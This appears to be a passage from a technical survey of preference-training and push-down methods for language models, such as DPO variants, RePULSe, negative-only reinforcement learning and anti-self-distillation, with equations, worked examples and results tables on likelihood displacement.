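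With f = 0.95, perplexity on held-out preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Answer quality changed much less. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.12 with f = 0.5, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.44 with f = 0.95. These scores suggest that very small factors are worse, but they show no clear trend among the higher values, so they are little help in choosing the best factor.

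DPO-Shift mainly addresses the second test, but it narrows the gap and applies the same factor to every pair, including pairs whose responses have little in common. Another approach is to remove pairs with very similar responses before training.

### Gradient-Gated DPO

A factor that depends on the rejected response can leave useful updates at full strength. Because squeezing is strongest when the rejected response is already very unlikely, Mouiche and Bahi replace the constant f with a gate that closes as that response's probability falls:

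g = σ(α(s − τ))

Here s measures how likely the rejected response is under the trained model, τ is a threshold, and α sets how sharply the gate closes. In one version, s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. In the other, it is the 10th percentile of those probabilities, which identifies responses that contain a few very unlikely tokens. Unlike the gate in Negative Self-Distillation, this one needs no negative teacher.

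With the default settings for the first version (τ = 0.10 and α = 50), the gate passes 99% of the rejected term at a mean token probability of 20%, half at 10%, and 8% at 5%. It never passes less than 0.7%. The second version uses τ = 0.005, which raises the minimum to 44%.

The gate also lets training raise the probability of the preferred response for longer. Under DPO, a collapse in the rejected response's probability widens the gap between the two responses, which can stop training from raising the preferred one. With the gate, a fall in the rejected response's probability counts for less, so this happens later.

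The table shows changes in log-probability for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Cal-DPO, a 2024 method, adds a penalty that pulls each response's log-probability towards a fixed distance from the reference model's. Here the target is 5 above for preferred responses and 5 below for rejected ones.

| Training | Gap | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
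| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate on mean probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate on unlikely tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

With gating, preferred responses became slightly more likely instead of less likely, and unrelated ones hardly fell in likelihood. Rejected responses still became less likely, by about 7 log units instead of 26. Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate, which suggests that any definite stopping point removes most of the problem.

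It is less certain how much selectivity helps. The gate on unlikely tokens passed 58% to 69% of the rejected term on average and could never pass less than 44%, yet it worked about as well as the gate that can almost close. Comparing the gates with a constant factor of around 0.6 on the rejected term would separate the benefit of choosing the right responses from the benefit of pushing less on all of them.

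Preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tested, but the need for a gate varied widely. On one dataset, DPO lowered preferred responses by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, and the gate on unlikely tokens made rejected responses slightly more likely than before training. After longer supervised fine-tuning, rejected responses rose by 2.17. The same failure appears in the last row of the DPO-Shift example, where the shared upward push outweighs the weakened downward push.

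The method therefore does well on the second test and, judging only by unrelated responses, on the third, but it risks doing worse on the first. The best threshold also depends on the model and data. The evidence that the answers improve is weak. Gated models won between 52% and 69% of comparisons with their ungated versions, but each comparison used only 30 prompts, and both kinds of model often repeated themselves.

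Related methods put the limit elsewhere. *ACPO* (2026), designed for models that process images and text, multiplies the rejected response's gradient by a coefficient between 0 and 1. The coefficient reaches zero when the rejected response has already lost probability and the preferred response's reward has passed a target. *SLIME* (2026) adds a supervised loss on the preferred response and penalises extremely low probabilities for individual tokens in the rejected one, on the grounds that much of a rejected response is fluent and partly correct. Im and colleagues found that a few tokens account for much of likelihood displacement, so a limit on single tokens may catch damage that an average over the whole response hides.

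### Replacing the KL divergence

DPO's loss comes from a reward problem with a KL penalty, so another way to change the push is to start from a different penalty. An f-divergence is any measure of the form

D(π ‖ ref) = Σ_y ref(y) · f(t), where t = π(y) / ref(y)

KL divergence is the case f(t) = t log t. The corresponding preference loss is

loss = −log σ(β f′(t_good) − β f′(t_bad))

where f′ is the slope of f. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give two conditions for a good choice of f. First, f′(t) must go to minus infinity as t approaches zero. This ensures that the optimum gives every response some probability, which the derivation of the loss requires. Secondly, f must have its minimum at t = 1 or above.

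The argument for the second condition has three steps:

1. The preference loss stays the same if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, so the loss does not show whether anything holds the other responses in place.
2. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the policy gains nothing by keeping a dataset response above the ratio t at which its own penalty is smallest.
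3. For t log t, that ratio is 1/e, or 0.37. The optimum of the restricted problem therefore gives both the preferred and the rejected response at most 37% of their reference probability.

KL fails the condition in this sense, but the result depends on how one writes f. Adding k(t − 1) to f leaves the full divergence unchanged, because both distributions sum to one, and leaves the preference loss unchanged, because the constant k cancels between the two responses. With f(t) = t log t − t + 1, the minimum is at t = 1, so KL meets the condition even though the loss is still exactly DPO. The condition therefore cannot by itself separate safe losses from unsafe ones. Pipano and colleagues claim only that it is necessary.

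Their own loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which gives f′(t) = (log t)/t. As the rejected response becomes less likely, f′ falls much faster than the logarithm in DPO, and the sigmoid soon saturates. If β = 0.01, as in their experiments, and the preferred response stays at its reference probability, SquaredPO at first pushes the rejected response down harder than DPO does. By the time that response is 200 times less likely than under the reference, SquaredPO's push has almost vanished, while DPO's is still at 97% of its initial strength. If the preferred response becomes less likely, the same steepness of f′ makes the loss push its probability back up.

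A drawback of f′ is that it peaks at t = e, so the loss does not push the preferred response to become more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference. Above that ratio the signs reverse, and the loss would make a rejected response even more likely, although training normally starts at t = 1 and moves the rejected response's ratio down from there.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise online posts. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with the untrained model's, and the table gives each trained model's win rate. The third method, χPO, combines KL with another divergence.

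| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but it barely improved on the untrained model. It may have been stable partly because it learned little in this task. The researchers used standard DPO hyperparameters and did not tune them for the new loss.

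The two methods differ more clearly in their effect on likelihoods. Among preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still lost some probability on average under SquaredPO, so it does better than DPO on the second test but does not pass it. The experiments did not measure what happened to flawed bystanders.

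### RePULSe

Limits on push-down protect a model from unnecessary updates, but reinforcement learning can push down too little. It directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model happens to write it, so these updates become less frequent as bad responses become rare. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that even a one-in-a-million failure matters in a system that answers billions of queries. Their method, RePULSe, searches for such responses and applies the push-down term to them.

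It defines a target distribution proportional to

p(y) · exp(−κ · r(y))

where r(y) is the reward of response y and κ is a positive constant. This favours responses that have low reward but that the model might still write. Suppose a bad response has a probability of one in 10,000, every other response has reward 0, and κr = −10 for the bad one. It then makes up 69% of the target distribution.

Each training step works as follows:

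1. A second language model, the proposal, writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The method weights each response to correct for the difference between the proposal and the target distribution.
3. Training moves the proposal towards the target. It minimises forward KL from the target, so that the proposal covers many kinds of bad response.
4. The main model receives gradient ascent on the weighted responses, along with an ordinary reinforcement learning update on its own samples.

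Gradient ascent on a fixed list of responses has no lower limit, but here the target moves with the model. With exact sampling, the average push-down gradient is the gradient of

log E_p[exp(−κ · r(y))]

This quantity cannot fall below −κ times the highest possible reward. In the example, once the bad response's probability has fallen to one in a million, the response makes up only 2% of the target and is pushed down little further. RePULSe therefore pushes hard on rare bad responses but still has a stopping point, although an inaccurate proposal could weaken this protection.

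In one early version of the method, the push-down loss scored each bad sample against the average of the other bad samples. This raised the probability of the least bad ones, and the model quickly learned to write poor responses.

In a small test, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2 to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of offensive completions exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a far lower level, with almost the same average reward. RePULSe also gave models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters a better trade-off between average reward and rare bad responses on prompts not seen in training. These models appeared to resist an optimised attack string better, but that test used only ten prompts.

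RePULSe addresses the first test for outputs that ordinary sampling misses. It also helps with the third, because its search can find unlabelled flaws if the reward model gives them low scores. Each update takes about twice as much computation as in standard training. With an equal number of samples, RePULSe gets half as many updates, and it fell well behind standard training with the full number of updates when the main model was far from convergence. The method also produces a proposal model built to write bad responses, which could cause harm if someone stole or released it.

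### Bad behaviour that a weak push leaves behind

The main objection to limiting the push is that even rare bad outputs may be too frequent to accept. Zhao and colleagues chose gradient ascent for this reason. They expected unlikelihood to work poorly on rare bad responses because it hardly pushes down improbable tokens, but they did not test this.

Most evaluations of unlearning use greedy decoding. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) instead drew k responses to each question and scored the one that revealed the most. Models trained with NPO and other common methods often appeared to have forgotten the material under greedy decoding, but revealed more of it as k increased. If each response has a 2% chance of leaking a fact, 64 responses have a 73% chance of leaking it at least once.

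One question asked which number would replace bus route 666 in Poland. After NPO, the greedy answer was irrelevant text, but one of 64 samples contained the correct number, 669. The same was true of a model retrained without the news articles. A correct answer among many samples can therefore be a lucky guess, so a fair test of forgetting compares how often the unlearned model and a retrained model give the correct answer. If the output is dangerous in itself, though, it doesn't matter whether the model remembered it or guessed it.

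Supporters of limited push-down reply that pushing harder on the same text does not solve the problem. In the *TOFU* experiments, gradient ascent pushed harder than NPO but was less successful at forgetting. The weight in NPO and the gate in Gradient-Gated DPO both respond to the probability of one particular wording, so they can shrink the push while the same fact remains likely in other words. A stronger push on the original wording may miss those other wordings too.

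The second reply is to update the list of bad outputs. Reisizadeh and colleagues do this with RULE. In each pass through the data, the current model answers the questions several times, and the method adds the leakiest answers to the material to be forgotten. On *TOFU*, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way leaked almost nothing in 128 attempts per question. On a benchmark of news articles, RULE beat earlier methods at most values of k but did not eliminate the leaks. Like RePULSe, it depends on an automatic score to recognise bad outputs, so it does not push down those that the score misses.

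## The view that push-down can do without a positive teacher

Most methods that limit the push-down term still train on good outputs, but some researchers leave them out. They argue that people and programs recognise bad outputs more reliably than good ones, and that a positive teacher can also do damage.

### Why bad examples can be more reliable

A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes may still be incorrect. Similarly, the preferred answer in human preference data is only the better of two, and both may be bad. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) found that the preferred answers in safety datasets were only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and that some were toxic.

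Duan and colleagues therefore tried to align a model using only answers that people had labelled as bad. Gradient ascent on those answers lowered the harmfulness score of Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, only from 1.36 to 1.21, while supervised training on the preferred answers lowered it to −0.35. But the supervised training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 38.6% to 33.2%.

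Their own method uses the loss

loss = −log σ(average of β log(p / ref) over the model's own responses − α log(p / ref) for the bad response)

Averaging over 11 responses dilutes the effect of any harmful one. The paper reports less harmful and more informative answers than earlier methods gave. The method needs no good answers from people, but it still has a positive term. The model serves as its own positive teacher, and some of its responses were generated under added moral instructions.

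### How sampling from the current model limits push-down

Reinforcement learning can train on failures alone. The update on a single failed response is as strong as in gradient ascent. But the training samples come from the model itself, so a response with probability p makes up only a fraction p of them, and its average update is p times as strong.

For a bad token with probability p_b, the average step changes its logit by −p_b(1 − p_b) and the logit of any other token j by +p_j · p_b. At p_b = 0.05, the bad logit falls by 0.0475, compared with 0.95 under gradient ascent and 0.05 under unlikelihood. Sampling thus shrinks the average step as the bad token becomes rare, as unlikelihood does through its loss. Training lowers the total probability of failure, which cannot go below zero. But rare failures survive, which is why RePULSe searches for them.

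Push-down does not weaken as a bad response becomes rarer if the samples come from an older model or a fixed dataset. Suppose a bad response had a probability of 5% when the dataset was made and has since fallen to 0.05%. It still makes up 5% of the data, so training pushes it down 100 times as hard as fresh sampling would. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) show in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the loss then has no lower limit. They trained Llama 3 8B on the original model's own solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's solutions did not state an answer in the required form.

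Their remedy multiplies the update on each failure by the response's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, capped at 1. In the example this factor is 0.01, so the push on the failure again weakens as the response becomes less likely. Correct solutions keep their full supervised update. Test accuracy was highest when correct solutions made up about 10–20% of the effective training data. Another remedy weakens the push on failures by shifting the baseline. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this amounts to adding a supervised term on the old data, so both remedies rely on some positive training.

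Correcting each token separately is not enough in long responses. If an early token has become extremely unlikely, the current model would almost never reach the tokens after it. But the probabilities of those later tokens, given the text before them, may have hardly changed, so a token-by-token correction leaves their updates at nearly full strength. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that removing only the unlikely token from the update did not prevent collapse. *BAPO* (2025) reports that failures often dominate training on old samples and suppress neutral or even correct actions.

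### Training on failures alone

If a grader marks every response right or wrong, the probability of failure is one minus the probability of success, so penalising failures gives exactly the same update as rewarding successes, on average over all possible samples. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity. But penalising a single failure has a different effect from rewarding a single success. The table shows the changes in logits for four possible answers, with a step size of 1.

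| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Model writes A and is rewarded | +0.70 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Model writes C and is penalised | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Average over all successes or all failures | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.20 | −0.04 |

Rewarding A, a correct answer, lowers the logit of the other correct answer. Penalising C, a wrong answer, raises the logits of both correct answers, but also raises the logit of D, which is wrong too. With only a few samples per problem, training on successes tends to favour the correct answers that happened to be sampled, while training on failures keeps probability on more alternatives.

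Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by training models on only one kind of sample. They used 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight responses to each and no KL penalty. They measured pass@k, the percentage of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
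|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Failures, with successes at weight 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone almost matched GRPO's first-attempt accuracy and did not reduce the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts, whereas training on successes alone did. The AIME results at 256 attempts are less certain, because the competition has only 30 problems and the gain over the untrained model is two problems.

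A second model, Qwen3-4B, has a mode for reasoning at length before answering, but the researchers trained it with this mode off. Training on failures raised its first-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieves with the mode on. Training on successes did not improve the score. The model already had the ability, and suppressing bad responses was enough to bring it out.

Zhu and colleagues explain the results by saying that penalizing a token redistributes its probability according to the model's existing distribution, since the other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their probabilities. The same formula produces squeezing, so the penalty changes the other tokens' relative probabilities. In the example above, A starts out three times as likely as B, and one penalty on C makes A 3.7 times as likely as B.

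Decugis and colleagues describe a different result under Adam, which rescales small updates as AdamW does. With this rescaling, all the tokens that never appear in the samples move by about the same amount. When penalties outweigh rewards, they all rise, even the implausible ones. This makes the model's outputs more random, which can help if they have become too repetitive, but too much randomness blocks learning. Decugis and colleagues recommend balancing rewards and penalties, and giving failures more weight only when outputs lose variety.

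Zhu and colleagues themselves saw performance decline after hundreds of updates on failures alone, and they avoided the decline by adding successes at a weight of 0.1. The successes are the model's own, so this mixture needs no outside teacher, but it still includes a positive term.

### Checks that can only reject

Even a small reward for success is risky if the grader accepts wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls a check one-sided when its rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not. The table shows how three such checks performed on responses from Qwen3-4B before training.

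| Check | Rejected responses that were wrong | Accepted responses that were wrong | Wrong responses that the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests for competition programs (CodeContests) | 100% | 21% | 91% |
| Format and domain rules for logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| The same model looking for errors in mathematics (OlympiadBench) | 96% | 46% | 13% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward every accepted response, including the wrong ones. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) applies the NPO loss to rejected responses and never directly raises an accepted one. It uses accepted responses only to set the strength of the push. For each prompt the model writes 16 responses, and the method multiplies the loss on each rejected one by

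(number accepted / 16)^γ

with γ = 1 by default. If four are accepted, each of the 12 rejected responses gets a weight of 0.25. If none are accepted, the weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Xu and colleagues reason that when every sample has failed, nothing indicates that the removed probability has anywhere better to go. Plain NPO, by contrast, would push hardest on exactly those prompts.

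With the weighting, NOPO did better than plain NPO. Across five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B solved an average of 52.1% of problems within 16 attempts after training with NOPO, compared with 49.4% after plain NPO, 48.3% after GRPO and 44.9% before training. The models were tested on the same problems they trained on, although training used only the one-sided checks. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on CodeContests and tested it on three other programming benchmarks, NOPO still raised the average from 23.7% to 29.5%, compared with 23.3% after GRPO.

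The results on CodeContests depend heavily on the number of attempts:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 66.9% |

With 512 attempts, the NOPO model solved 40 problems that the original could not and failed on only two that the original could solve. But GRPO was much better for a user who sees a single answer, even though it had rewarded some wrong programs.

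The first-attempt scores and the error rates of the public tests imply that the tests rejected about 68% of the model's programs both before and after NOPO. Training suppressed particular failures, but other failures largely replaced them. The gain was in the variety of programs, which helps when a reliable grader can later pick out the correct one. The share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 21% to 17%, so failures that the tests missed did not become more common.

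Training was also short, at 150 steps or fewer. Methods that relied mainly on failures could become increasingly random if training continued, so Xu and colleagues kept the last checkpoint saved before this happened.

### Teachers that have seen the answer

A positive teacher can make a model worse even when its answers are correct. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model on problems it often got wrong. Without help, it used about 183 expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "perhaps", per response. When given a full solution, it used nine, and its responses were about a seventh as long.

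They then trained the model on 800 correct responses of each kind:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Correct responses written alone | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct responses written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

Every training response was correct, so filtering out wrong answers would not have prevented the damage. The guided responses rely on information that the model will not have when it is used, so copying them teaches the artificial confidence that Pei and colleagues warned about.

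On-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes the text, did similar harm. It lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40% in relative terms, whereas GRPO raised it slightly. The harm was smaller when the teacher saw the final write-up of the solution without the reasoning that led to it. The harm was greater when the teacher was updated along with the student, because each became more confident in turn.

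The guided responses were also much shorter, so the loss of expressed doubt may not explain the whole decline. To test this explanation more directly, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express doubt, even in correct responses. Accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This supports their explanation and shows that a badly chosen push-down term can do the same kind of damage as a badly chosen teacher.

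The harm from self-distillation depends on the task. In chemistry, where the dataset had six main types of problem and the test used the same ones, self-distillation shortened responses and improved accuracy faster than GRPO. Doubt matters more on unfamiliar problems.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, turn the informed teacher into a negative one. For each token the student writes, let u be the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Words such as "Wait" and "Maybe" have a negative u, because the teacher already knows the answer. Ordinary self-distillation adds u to the token's advantage and so penalises them. Anti-Self-Distillation instead adds a multiple of

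−½ [log(1 + e^u) − log 2]

This is a bonus of 0.35, its upper limit, at u = −20 and a penalty of 1.66 at u = 4. Training therefore pushes down tokens that the answer makes more likely. Negative Self-Distillation also uses a negative teacher, but gives it a bad habit instead of the answer.

Shen and colleagues added each signal to GRPO and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | No training | GRPO | With self-distillation | With Anti-Self-Distillation |
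|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.6% | 51.3% | 45.9% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7% | 57.4% | 30.6% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.5% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 66.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 43.0% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version | 62.0% | 64.1% | 62.6% | 66.2% |

The positive teacher made GRPO worse for all five models, and reversing its signal made GRPO better. Both results use each method's best checkpoint, so they don't show any later decline. The reversed signal also needed a safeguard that switches it off when the teacher's predictions become too certain. Without the safeguard, two Qwen models learned faster at first and then collapsed around step 90. GRPO still rewarded correct answers throughout, so the experiment is evidence against one kind of positive teacher, not against positive training in general.

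### When the remaining outputs are bad

The main objection to training on failures alone is that the result depends on the quality of what the model would write instead. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers to a mathematics problem are correct, 60% are wrong and rejected, and 10% are wrong but accepted. If training removes the rejected answers and leaves the rest in proportion, 75% of the answers are correct. Now suppose that a model's responses to a dangerous request are 1% refusals, 60% harmful answers that a check catches, and 39% harmful answers that it misses. The same ideal removal leaves the model refusing 2.5% of the time and giving harmful answers the other 97.5%.

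The share of accepted answers that are wrong is a rough guide to this risk. It was 21% for the programming problems but 73% for the logic puzzles, so even if training removed every puzzle answer the check rejected, most of the remaining ones would be wrong.

Zhu and colleagues accept part of this objection. They recommend their method for models with strong prior knowledge, and tested it only on Qwen models. *R3L* (2026) argues that when most samples are failures, pushing them down can make a model unlearn structured behaviour altogether. NOPO avoids this by skipping prompts on which every sample fails, but that leaves the model's behaviour on those prompts unchanged, even if that behaviour is harmful.

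Supporters can answer that a safety-trained model already refuses many harmful requests, so it has a good alternative. That is less true in a prefilling attack, where the likely continuations of the harmful opening are harmful too. The argument that good outputs are hard to certify is also weaker here, since a refusal is easy to check and Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that supervised refusals provided most of the protection.

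## Does supervising the good output decide where the removed probability goes?

Supervising refusals protects a model only if refusals gain the probability that training takes from harmful answers. When training can set each logit separately, a supervised term raises the good output's logit at every step. In a neural network, however, training on one output also changes the logits of others. In some experiments, much of the removed probability went to the opposite of the good output, although supporters of a supervised term expect it to direct where that probability goes.

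### Training on one prompt and one word

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) reduced preference training to its simplest case, a single prompt with a preferred and a rejected response of one token each. Each prompt gave the model a statement and asked whether it would say such a thing. The researchers first used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the models on 1,000 of these prompts. The labels were words such as "No", "Never" or "Maybe" for statements claiming that the ends justify the means, and "Yes" or "Sure" for the rest.

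The researchers then ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten random prompts for each pair of words. They discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step, to rule out unstable training as an explanation for the results.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
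| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the preferred word lost probability to variants of itself, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement. When the two words had similar meanings, words that contradicted the preferred one also gained probability, which they call catastrophic displacement.

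The effect occurs not only with DPO but also with IPO, a preference loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses. In OLMo trained with IPO, the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, while "Yes" and "Sure" became more likely. Without the supervised stage, the effect was less common, and only Gemma moved noticeable probability to words with a different meaning.

The table gives the largest fall between any two steps, and many of the falls did not last. In OLMo, "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers after five steps in all eight stable runs, with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25, variants of "no" had replaced it. In Gemma, "No" was on average 0.84 more likely after 100 steps than at the start, and in Llama "Sure" was 0.86 more likely. These experiments show that preference training can make the opposite of the preferred word more likely, even when training on a single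 example. They also suggest that the danger is greatest early in training, as in the confident error example, where a flawed bystander's probability rose before it fell.

### Why the opposite word can gain

A language model's final layer computes each token's logit as the dot product of a hidden vector h, which encodes the text so far, and that token's output vector W. All tokens share h, so changing h to lower one logit also changes most of the others.

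DPO moves h in the direction W_g − W_b, the good token's output vector minus the bad token's. Razin and colleagues prove that the bystander z with the largest value of

W_z · (W_g − W_b)

then gains the most log-probability. The bystander's own probability does not affect this ranking, whereas under squeezing the most likely token gains the most.

When the good and bad words are similar, W_g − W_b may have little to do with the good word. The subtraction removes what the two vectors share, which can be most of their meaning. In Gemma, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. The component at right angles was longer for every pair of words in the table, in all three models.

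The good word can lose probability too. When h moves, its log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − p_g)|W_g|² + p_b|W_b|² − (1 − p_g + p_b)(W_g · W_b) − Σ_z p_z W_z · (W_g − W_b)

where the sum runs over the bystanders. The first two terms are never negative. The third lowers the good word when its vector resembles the bad word's, and the last lowers it when likely bystanders lie in the direction in which h is moving.

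Training also changes the output vectors, which adds (1 − p_g + p_b)|h|² to the rate. This term is never negative, so if h stayed fixed, the good word could not lose probability. Razin and colleagues conclude that squeezing cannot fully explain likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland analysed squeezing with fixed features, and in that setting the upward push on the good word always offsets the probability it loses to squeezing.

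### A three-word example

Suppose a model can answer only "No", "Never" or "Yes", with these output vectors and probabilities:

| | Output vector | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No (good) | (1, 0) | 0.85 |
| Never (bad) | (2, −1) | 0.05 |
| Yes (bystander) | (−1, 0) | 0.10 |

Training changes only h. The update direction is (1, 0) − (2, −1) = (−1, 1). A step of size 1 in this direction lowers the logit of "Never" by 3, but it also lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. The average logit change, weighted by probability, is −0.90. Subtracting this average gives log-probability changes of −0.10 for "No", −2.10 for "Never" and +1.90 for "Yes".

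These figures are rates for very small steps. A step of size 1 has a larger effect, leaving "No" at 0.53 and "Yes" at 0.46.

The update already includes supervision, because DPO's direction is a supervised push on the good word plus gradient ascent on the bad one, in equal parts:

| Part of the update | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised push on "No" | +0.025 | +0.125 | −0.275 |
| Gradient ascent on "Never" | −0.125 | −2.225 | +2.175 |
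| Total | −0.100 | −2.100 | +1.900 |

The supervised push is weak because "No" is already likely. It also raises "Never", whose vector points partly in the same direction. Gradient ascent is strong because "Never" is unlikely, and most of its side effect falls on "Yes".

More supervision changes the result, as does a gentler push-down term:

| Training | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO direction, extra supervised term of weight 4 | 0 | −1.60 | +0.80 |
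| DPO direction, extra supervised term of weight 7 | +0.08 | −1.23 | −0.03 |
| Unlikelihood at weight 1, supervision at weight 1 | +0.018 | +0.008 | −0.161 |
| Unlikelihood at weight 1.5, supervision at weight 1 | +0.015 | −0.051 | −0.103 |
| Unlikelihood at weight 3, supervision at weight 1 | +0.005 | −0.226 | +0.068 |

An extra supervised term of weight 4 keeps "No" exactly level, but "Yes" still gains 0.80. All the probability taken from "Never" goes to "Yes", since 0.05 × 1.60 equals 0.10 × 0.80. A developer who tracked only the good and bad words would not notice a problem. "Yes" stops gaining only when the extra weight reaches about 6.9.

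Unlikelihood and supervision at equal weight raise "No" and lower "Yes", but they also raise "Never" slightly, so the combination fails the first test of safety. With supervision kept at weight 1, "Never" starts to fall when the unlikelihood weight passes 1.07, "Yes" starts to rise at 2.4, and "No" starts to fall at 3.8. All three words move in the right direction only when the unlikelihood weight is between 1.07 and 2.4.

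These thresholds all come from one ratio, the strength of the supervised push divided by that of the push-down, where gradient ascent at weight 1 has strength 1. "No" rises if the ratio is above 5, "Yes" falls if it is above 7.9, and "Never" falls if it is below 17.8. DPO starts with a ratio of 1. Unlikelihood and supervision at equal weight have a ratio of 19, because the unlikelihood loss multiplies the push on "Never" by its odds, 0.05/0.95. Unlikelihood therefore does better here only because it pushes "Never" down less. DPO with an extra supervised weight of 10 would also be in the safe range.

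A supervised term can thus control where the probability goes, but only if its strength suits the vectors involved. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of bystander tokens, each with its own threshold.

The example probably exaggerates the danger because it keeps the output vectors fixed. If they were trained at the same rate as h, their updates would raise "No" and lower "Yes". With the hidden vector that produces these probabilities, this effect would be larger than the effect of updating h. But most of a real network's parameters affect the logits by changing h, so the risk remains.

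### What the theory says about supervised terms

In an appendix, Razin and colleagues extend their analysis to losses with a supervised term. For a single preference pair and a supervised weight of λ, the log-probability of the preferred response changes at the rate

original rate + λ · |∇ log p_good|²

where ∇ log p_good is the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the parameters. The added part is never negative, so a large enough λ keeps the preferred response from falling. In the three-word example, the original rate is −0.10 and the squared gradient is 0.025, which is why "No" holds level at a weight of 4. Giving the preferred response more weight than the rejected one inside the preference loss has a similar effect.

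These results cover only the preferred response. The same calculation for a bystander z adds

λ · (∇ log p_z · ∇ log p_good)

which can be positive or negative. Supervision lowers a bystander whose gradient opposes the good response's, and raises one whose gradient resembles it. That helps if the similar response is a paraphrase, but it does harm if the response shares most of the good one's wording and contains a flaw. The theory therefore supports supervision as a remedy for falling good outputs, which is the second test, and offers no general promise about flawed bystanders, which is the third.

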